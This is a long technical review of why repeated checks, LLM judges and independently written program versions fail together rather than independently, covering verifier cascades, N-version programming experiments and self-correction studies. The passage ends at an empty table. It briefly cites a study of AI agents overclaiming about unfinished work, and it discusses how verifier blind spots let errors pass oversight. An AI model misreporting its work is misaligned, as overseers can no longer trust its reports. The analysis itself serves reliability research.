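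When the correlation ρ is 0.3, three votes are worth 1.9 independent ones, nine are worth 2.6 and a hundred are worth 3.3. Adding more votes can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 3.33. Survey researchers use the same correction when they interview people in clusters. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies it to rule-based answer checkers, treating a model's answers to the same prompt as a cluster. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a study in which nine leading model judges were worth about two independent votes.

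The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but it doesn't determine how often a majority will be wrong, because that also depends on whether some questions mislead most of the voters. Suppose that voters have a 20% chance of error on half of all questions and never err on the other half. They are wrong 10% of the time on average, ρ is 0.11, and a large enough group is always right. Now suppose that the chance of error is 60% on one question in 26 and 8% on the others. The average error and ρ are exactly the same, but a large group is wrong on 3.8% of questions.

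### Why each extra check adds less

Shared errors are more harmful in a series of checks than in a vote, because each check receives only the answers that the earlier ones accepted, whereas every voter gets the same question.

The generator in the earlier example gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and its check has *t* = 95% and *a* = 30%. Suppose that 50 of the 200 wrong answers are in the check's blind spot and always pass, while each of the other 150 has a 1 in 15 chance of passing. One check then lets through 50 + 10 = 60 wrong answers, so *a* is still 30%. The last column of the table shows the results expected if errors were independent.

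| Checks | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 722 | 50.7 | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 685.9 | 50.0 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 479.0 | 50.0 | 90.5% | practically 100% |
| 28 | 190.3 | 50.0 | 79.2% | practically 100% |

The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers that reach it. Most of these come from the blind spot, so the second check accepts 84% of the wrong answers that reach it. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.2 for the first check to 1.1 for the second. The third check accepts almost 99% of the remaining wrong answers but only 95% of the right ones, so it lowers reliability. After 28 checks, an accepted answer is less likely to be right than it would be with no checks.

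Aksu had left the theory of partly correlated checks as an open problem, and Jiangang Han addressed it in July 2026 in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Han gives every wrong answer its own probability of passing a check, so that *a* is the average of these probabilities over the generator's errors. A wrong answer with probability *q* of passing one check passes *k* of them with probability *q*ᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that survive *k* checks is therefore the average of *q*ᵏ, which Han writes as *m*ₖ. If the checks never reject a right answer, then

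odds after *k* checks = original odds / *m*ₖ.

When every error has the same chance of passing, *m*ₖ is *a*ᵏ, and the formula becomes Aksu's law. If the chances differ, *m*ₖ is larger than *a*ᵏ from the second check onward. Han proves that, for any such distribution of *q*, each further check multiplies the odds by a smaller factor than the one before, because the errors that survive are increasingly those most likely to pass again.

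Han's first table starts from a generator that is right half the time. The checks accept every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks | Share right if independent | Share right in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, errors are 20 times as common as independence predicts, and with ten they are about 3,000 times as common. The gap keeps widening because the error rate falls more slowly when errors are shared. If the checks were independent, going from five to ten would divide the error rate by about 400. In Han's example, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to *k*^−1.63, where *k* is the number of checks, so doubling *k* divides it by about 3. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would take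 six independent checks, but about 65 checks in Han's example.

No error in this example is certain to pass, so enough checks could still reach any target. But if the checks share a blind spot, so that a fraction *s* of the generator's errors always passes, they can multiply the odds by at most 1/*s*, however many there are. In the example with 1,000 questions, *s* is one quarter, so the odds can rise from 4:1 to at most 16:1, or 94.1%. The checks in that example stay below this limit because they also reject right answers.

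### When more checks do harm

Real checks also pass some right answers more readily than others. A reviewer may approve nearly all correct code in a conventional style but often reject correct code in an unusual one. Han therefore gives each right answer its own probability of passing. After *k* checks, the odds that a surviving answer is right are the original odds multiplied by the share of right answers that survive and divided by the share of wrong answers that survive.

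Additional checks keep helping if most of the answers that are almost certain to pass are right. If most of them are wrong, additional checks eventually remove right answers faster than wrong ones, and reliability falls toward zero. In Han's second table, the checks accept an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2, but near-certain acceptance is more common among the wrong answers.

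| Checks | Share right if independent | Share right in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 15 | 99.9994% | 69.1% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks, even if more checks take no extra time or money. An operator who relied on the average likelihood ratio would wrongly expect every added check to help.

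Han suggests that retrying after a rejection avoids this problem, because a rejected right answer then requires only another attempt. Retrying does maintain the amount of output, but reliability stays the same, as it did in the earlier loop with random slips. With three checks from the blind-spot example, 93.2% of accepted answers are right however often the system tries again. Iyengar's formula for systems that generate many candidates gives the same limit, which depends on the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers.

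### What this means for the objection

A single check improves reliability whenever *t* is greater than *a*. This holds however much the check's errors overlap with the generator's, because *a* already includes that overlap. Han cites an average of 64.5% of a model's errors surviving its self-check. At that rate, a check that accepts 95% of right answers would still raise reliability from 80% to 85.5%.

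The figure for *a* has to come from this generator's own errors. If the same check accepts only 10% of the errors in a general test collection, an operator who uses that number will expect 97.4% instead of 85.5%. Likewise, in Paranj's example, a second model is assumed to catch 95% of the first model's errors. The 99.75% that Paranj disputes is correct if that rate holds for the first model's own errors, but too high if it describes errors in general and the first model's are harder to spot.

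Paranj also expects a third model to pass the faulty access policy for the same reason as the second, and Han's theory supports the sceptics on this point. The first check's rates, however carefully measured, do not show how much the next check will add, because that depends on how many of the errors that got past the first check will also get past the next.

### Estimating the correlation

Han's method for measuring this starts with wrong answers from the generator whose errors someone has already identified. The operator runs the same check twice on each. The share of verdicts that accept gives *a*, and the share of errors accepted both times gives *m*₂. The correlation is

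ρ = (*m*₂ − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

In the blind-spot example, about 51 of the 200 wrong answers pass both times, compared with the 18 expected if the two checks were independent. So *m*₂ is 0.253 and ρ is 0.78, which strongly suggests that further checks of this kind will add little. Han tested the estimator on 4,000 simulated errors. When the true correlation was 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value.

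The ceiling is much harder to measure, since it depends on whether some errors always pass or only nearly always do. Han simulated one check that always accepts 10% of errors and another that has a 97% chance of accepting those same errors each time. Starting from even odds, repeating the first check can never raise confidence in an accepted answer past 91%, while repeating the second can bring it close to 100%. But an error with a 97% chance of passing gets through five checks in a row 86% of the time, so five verdicts per error hardly distinguish the two. Fifty verdicts do, because such an error passes all 50 only 22% of the time.

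The simulated data came from the model that Han was fitting, so the tests show that the estimator works if the theory is right, but not that real checks follow the theory. Han also treats the checks as interchangeable, so each error has the same probability of passing every check. This fits one language model that gives several verdicts. It fits less well when an operator follows Han's advice and adds a check from a different model family, or one that uses other evidence, because an error may then be likely to pass one check and unlikely to pass the other.

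### A limit on the information in self-checks

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, uses information theory to make a more general argument, which also covers checks that give a score instead of a verdict. Let *T* be whether an answer is right, *G* the answer itself and *S* the score the model gives it. Let *Z* describe the weaknesses that the model brings to both writing and checking, for example by sorting questions into types that it handles badly. Brilliant assumes that once *G* and *Z* are known, the score provides no further evidence about *T*. It follows that

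information in *S* about *T*, given *G* ≤ information in *Z* about *T*, given *G*.

The limit holds because *S* and *Z* together contain at least as much information about *T* as *S* does alone and, by the assumption, no more than *Z* does alone. With a similar assumption about repeated checks, the same limit holds for any number of them. A model that approves its answer ten times may therefore provide little more evidence than one that approves it once, even if its stated confidence grows each time.

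The assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A model that checks an answer can also reread the question and solve it another way, which may give it evidence unrelated to *Z*. The check in the blind-spot example catches 14 out of 15 errors outside its blind spot, which it could not do if it got no information from the question. Brilliant presents the assumption as describing one particular way to fail, not self-checks in general, and exempts proof checkers and tests, which have their own access to the truth.

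The limit may also be too loose to be useful. Anyone who defines *Z* after seeing the results can include every difference between right and wrong answers in it, and the inequality then rules nothing out. A useful limit would require defining the model's weaknesses in advance and showing that they reveal little about which answers are right. Brilliant suggests starting from an existing list of 17 types of error but has not measured how much they reveal. Brilliant also recommends having a fresh copy of the model check an answer without seeing the reasoning that produced it, but calls this a rule of thumb that the theory does not justify.

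### Repeated checks on real models

Iyengar's experiments come closest to testing these ideas on real checks, although they use majority votes instead of requiring every check to accept. Eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

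Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the true-accept rate rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the false-accept rate also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so an acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the nine calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. When the system had 64 candidate answers to choose from, the share of questions it got right rose by 4.8 percentage points. More calls to the same judges can therefore help on one kind of question and not on another.

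Other studies used a single judge repeatedly. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge each mathematical proof up to 64 times. They chose this model because it was fairly weak, and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. More judgments caught more invalid proofs at first, but the gains then levelled off. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and attributes the diminishing returns to biases that the evaluations share on harder examples. In *SETS* (2025), repeating self-checks made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the improvement soon stopped.

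A language model that judges the same case repeatedly often gives the same verdict. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 eight times per case whether an AI agent had been honest about unfinished work. All eight verdicts matched in 705 of 774 cases. The study does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the agreement could come from reliable judgments as well as from repeated mistakes.

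Changing the checking task can catch more errors than repeating it. Nie and colleagues had a model search a proof piece by piece for possible errors, then judge in separate calls whether each one was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On Putnam mathematics competition problems, with both methods limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid proofs, this caught 70.4% of invalid proofs, compared with 38.4% for a vote of 16 ordinary judgments by the same model. This reduced *a* from about 62% to about 30%. The method also beat voting on a second set of proofs, from research mathematics, when both used the same amount of text.

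A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases in which a cheaper, faster kind of automated grader was confident and wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent of the grader's. The grader's most confident errors are an extreme sample, but across all its errors the language models still repeated its answers more often than independence would predict.

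## Experiments with separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee predicted that separately written programs would share failures, but they could not predict how many from their theory. Researchers have since counted these shared failures by having many people, and more recently many language models, write the same program, then running every version on the same inputs.

These experiments test *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

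Some real systems run two versions of a program and treat a disagreement as a sign of failure. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect if two programs differ by too much for too long, and Swedish railway signals, which turn red if two programs disagree. Both systems can respond safely when they detect a failure. But if the two programs make the same mistake, they agree, and the system doesn't detect it.

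### Knight and Leveson's 27 versions

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a version of a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads a set of radar points, tests fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of these results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

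Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each student's version got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million new random inputs, which they estimated to equal about twenty years of real use.

The programs rarely failed. Six never did, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

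Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of inputs on which three or more failed would have been less than one.

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

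Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in total, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They give two examples of shared faults:

- Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but cosines hardly change near 0° and 180°, so with limited precision two different angles can look equal.
- More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

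The faults that occurred in only one version were more ordinary, such as a function that sometimes returned no value. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch such faults more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, testing improves the programs but makes their remaining failures more alike. Knight and Leveson also asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

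Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that, on average, a single version failed on 702 of the million inputs and a majority vote of three versions failed on 37, a reduction by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 input, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and said that N-version programming might still work, perhaps with more versions.

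### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly objected that a careless process had produced the shared faults. They said that students had written the programs for a class, that nobody had imposed a development method, and that 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be adequate for life-critical software, but pointed out that their versions failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Shared failures were not limited to inexperienced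 programmers either. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a student who had none.

The critics also cited a conflicting result from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. Six teams used six programming languages, and only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. They had found many such cases in their own programs, and the Los Angeles study had not published the failure data needed to test independence. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

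Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of the versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, the voter can detect that there is no majority. This difference matters when a system can stop safely, as the Swedish railway signals can. Knight and Leveson counted having no usable answer as a failure, because the purpose of voting is to keep the service running. When they repeated the vote separately on each of the 241 results, as a critic had suggested, the outcome was the same.

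### The NASA study and a later repetition

A better-controlled experiment led to the same conclusion about independence. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers at four universities had written and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, took part in the experiment.

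The versions went through more than 1,200 tests before the main trial of 920,746 inputs. Seven of the twenty never failed in the trial, but on some inputs two to eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson report in their reply an average failure rate of 0.6% for one version and 0.02% for three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 30.

In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) traced the joint failures in these programs to their causes. They found that versions could fail together because of conceptually unrelated errors as well as related ones. Comparing lists of faults would therefore miss some joint failures, which supports Knight and Leveson's answer to the Los Angeles study.

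Seventeen years after the NASA programmers, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same aerospace program from a corrected specification. Michael Lyu, another of Knight and Leveson's critics, and his colleagues tested the resulting programs on 100,000 inputs in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005). Only four versions failed, and there were 57 joint failures, each involving two versions.

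The total number of joint failures was close to the 63 or so expected if the four versions failed independently, but individual pairs did not fail independently. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with an expected 8, and another never failed together, compared with an expected 17. The versions' faults showed up under different combinations of sensor failures, which sometimes overlapped and sometimes excluded each other. In this case the two effects happened to cancel out in the total.

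Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but they mistakenly count each joint failure against only one group of three. Any two versions appear together in 32 of the 5,984 possible groups. After correcting for this, the average version failed 139 times in the 100,000 runs, and the average majority vote of three versions failed 0.3 times. Voting therefore still made the system about 460 times as reliable, the largest improvement in any of these experiments.

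Cai and colleagues' list of faults also shows that separately written programs can share faults in the easy parts of a problem, not only the hard ones. The most widely shared fault during development, made by 13 of the 34 teams, was in the display, one of the simplest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave the display too little attention because it looked easy.

### Several versions or one good one

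Even if voting helps, three versions cost more than one, and the money could instead go into improving a single version. Boeing chose one carefully developed program for the 777, while Airbus has at least partly relied on different versions. In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton compared the two strategies using existing data. He accepted that versions do not fail independently, but concluded that using several was still significantly more reliable than using the best single version that methods of the time could produce. He also concluded that the extra versions were worth their cost where failure is expensive.

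Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable on average than a single version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) takes the opposite view, citing a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha found that a project with limited time and money should almost always spend both on one version.

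Knight and Leveson's data partly support both sides. A single version would have to be 19 times as reliable as the average version to match the average majority vote of three versions. Eight of the 27 versions did better than that, but all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have picked the eight in advance.

More testing might have found the faults. A program with the average failure rate of 0.07% has only a 13% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests, but it would almost certainly fail at least one of 10,000. Testing on this scale requires knowing the right answers, which Knight and Leveson got from their reference program. A project without one may find it easier to write three versions and compare them.

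### Why testing cannot confirm independence

Testing alone cannot show that either strategy works for the most critical software. Regulators require that an airliner's flight controls should not fail catastrophically in the lifetime of the whole fleet, which engineers usually interpret as less than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to measure such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

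If versions fail independently, the system's failure rate can be calculated from theirs, even when it is too low to measure by testing. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, a rate that testing can measure, and the system runs them once a second. With independence, the chance that a majority will fail on the same run in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the same measurements allow anything from zero to about 1%.

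Engineers can justify the multiplication only by showing that joint failures are as rare as independence predicts, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failures. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

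A more sophisticated model of shared failures does not solve the problem, because its parameters or formula would also need checking at these failure rates. Experiments can show that independence fails in fairly unreliable programs, but for extremely reliable ones, Butler and Finelli write, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

Many systems have easier targets. Littlewood and colleagues report that British regulators accepted a rate of one failure per 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. Engineers can test a voting system as a whole against such a target, without assuming anything about whether its programs fail independently.

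### The same program written by coding agents

Language models have removed most of the work of writing extra versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents, which are systems that let a language model write, run and revise code, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They had 23 models each try to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve produced no program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

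On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 students' programs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Only about 30 would be expected among the rest. The excess also appears within each language. For example, two or more of the 13 Pascal versions failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than 3 would be expected.

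Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90°, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them. The programs could therefore report that the points did not fit when they did.

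This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. In 121 pairs of versions, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agents. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification doesn't define how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary mathematical error.

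Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a majority vote of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The typical case changed much less than the average. The median number of failures was zero for both single versions and groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups. The very bad version contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average, and the other 47 versions average 173. Voting reduced the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419.

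The published figures fit the explanation that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Voting cannot correct these failures in a group that contains at least two of the 18, and 5,406 groups do. If each of those groups fails 419 times, the average over all groups is 130.96, close to the reported 130.99.

On this reading, shared failures account for about 157 of the 387 failures in the single-version average, and voting reduces them only to 131. Voting eliminates almost all of the other 230, which mostly come from one version. Because fewer than half of the versions share the mistake, larger votes would reduce the shared failures further, but slowly. Groups of five would still average about 111 failures on the inputs involved, while a vote among all 48 versions would get those inputs right by 30 to 18.

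In hindsight, choosing any one of the admitted versions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have worked better than voting, because all 11 ran without a failure. However, the experiment covered only one program, with a single attempt for each combination of model and language, so it does not show that Codex would be the best choice elsewhere.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

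In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a study of far more problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts for every combination of language and prompt.

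The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models and discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. They ran each remaining program on about 30 tests, including edge cases such as the largest allowed input. Here a program, or a group of voting programs, counts as reliable only if it passes every test for its problem.

Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with majority voting among three programs and 0.91 among five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that improvement and groups of five 44%. With independent failures, five programs would have reached a reliability of about 0.95.

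The comparison assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test, so tests that are hard for every program also count as evidence against independence. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing edge cases separately. They found that 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases.

The table gives the share of the possible gain that voting achieved, depending on whether the programs in a group had something in common.

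| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models makes by far the largest difference. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with further attempts of their own. Changing the language helps a little, and changing the prompt hardly helps, even when the prompt asks for something unconventional. This supports the sceptics' claim that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, although repeated attempts by the same model still achieved about a quarter of the gain.

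Some pairs of models combine much better than others. Groups of three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 69%. For two of the weaker models, voting among five programs made the results worse.

Diversity mattered less than the quality of the models. Groups of five programs from one model had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Newer models might combine better, because the twelve tested did not include the largest available, and the failures of the stronger ones overlapped less with those of other models.

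Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A vote among such programs can correct errors on some inputs, but their approaches to the problem are more alike than their different failures suggest.

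### How much voting gained

The five experiments used different programs and inputs, but each allows a comparison between the average single version and the average majority vote of three versions.

| Experiment | Failure rate, one version | Failure rate, three versions | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.0037% | 19 |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 |
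| Cai and colleagues | 0.14% | 0.0003% | 460 |
| Ron and colleagues | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |

The last row counts programs that fail at least one test, not individual failures, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

These experiments run every version on the same inputs and check the answers against a reference, so joint failures can be counted directly. The counts show that versions can't be assumed to fail independently in general, and that voting can help even when they don't. The size of the benefit depends mainly on how many versions share the most common mistake. In the Hong Kong experiment, no input caused more than two of the 34 versions to fail, while about 18 of the 48 agent-written programs seem to have made the same error about circles. An engineer therefore can't apply the improvement factor from one of these experiments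 to a new system, but can run the candidate versions on the same test inputs and count how often most of them fail together.

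## Experiments in which a model revises its own answer

Even programs written by people who never met share some failures. A language model's revision of its own answer is less independent still, because it comes from the same model and starts from the first answer. In the usual experiment on self-correction, the model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer again, with an instruction to look for mistakes and answer once more but no new evidence. In some versions, it writes a critique before revising.

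### Early hopes and how they faded

In 2023 several self-revision methods seemed to bring large gains. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its output and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, a model writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next attempt. Researchers hoped that recognising an error would be easier than avoiding it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on information that a real user would not have. Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not then change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without this help. The table shows the share of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice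 test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, using correct answers | Revised once without them | Revised twice without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The GPT-4 results come from only 200 questions per test, so the drop from 95.5% to 91.5% is a net loss of eight correct answers. But no model scored higher after the second round than it had at the start on any test. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to reconsider made it more likely to choose another option.

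In one Self-Refine task, writing a sentence that includes every word on a list, revision raised the score from 44 to 67. But the instructions for revising explained the task better than the instructions for the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found both problems in other studies. They proposed that experiments should not use correct answers during revision and should start from the best first answer the model can produce. Studies that claim revision is the best method should also compare it with alternatives that use a similar amount of computation, such as voting among several answers. The rules apply to negative results too, since a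 poor revision prompt can make the method look worse than it is.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Revision also worked when the model had extensive training in correction or reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code.

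### When a second answer raises accuracy

A revision can change accuracy in only two ways: by repairing wrong answers and by spoiling right ones. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong first answers that it repairs, and the *harm rate* is the share of right first answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, combines the two rates in an accounting identity, where "accuracy" is the share of first answers that are right:

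change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate.

Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. If 60% of its first answers are right, then out of every 100 answers it repairs 12 and spoils 1.2, and accuracy rises by 10.8 percentage points. If 95% of its first answers are right, it repairs 1.5 and spoils 1.9, and accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

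Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the recovery rate divided by the harm rate equals the odds that a first answer is right. In this example the ratio is 15, so revision helps only if first answers are right less than 93.75% of the time. The more accurate a model is, the lower its harm rate has to be for the same procedure to help.

A model can have a high recovery rate and still gain no accuracy from revision. Suppose all errors are random slips, every attempt has an 80% chance of being right, and the model ignores its first answer and tries again. It then repairs 80% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones, which leaves accuracy at 80%. If all errors are systematic and the model repeats every answer, it repairs none and spoils none, so accuracy again stays the same. Revision improves accuracy only if the model can at least partly tell its wrong answers from its right ones,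 or can use the first answer to produce a better second one.

The identity also explains the early results. Using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising sets the harm rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA by correcting 57% of its wrong answers in up to two rounds. When the correct answers weren't used to stop revision, the same model changed so many right answers to wrong ones that its accuracy fell by about half.

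### Errors planted in a model's answer

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because nothing leads it to reconsider. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and letting the model continue. This is possible because chat models receive a conversation as text, with markers that show which parts come from the user and which from the model. If the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, it must have had the knowledge to correct it in both cases.

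Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer despite the planted error. The last column shows the results when Tsui also added "Wait" after an error in the model's reply.

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
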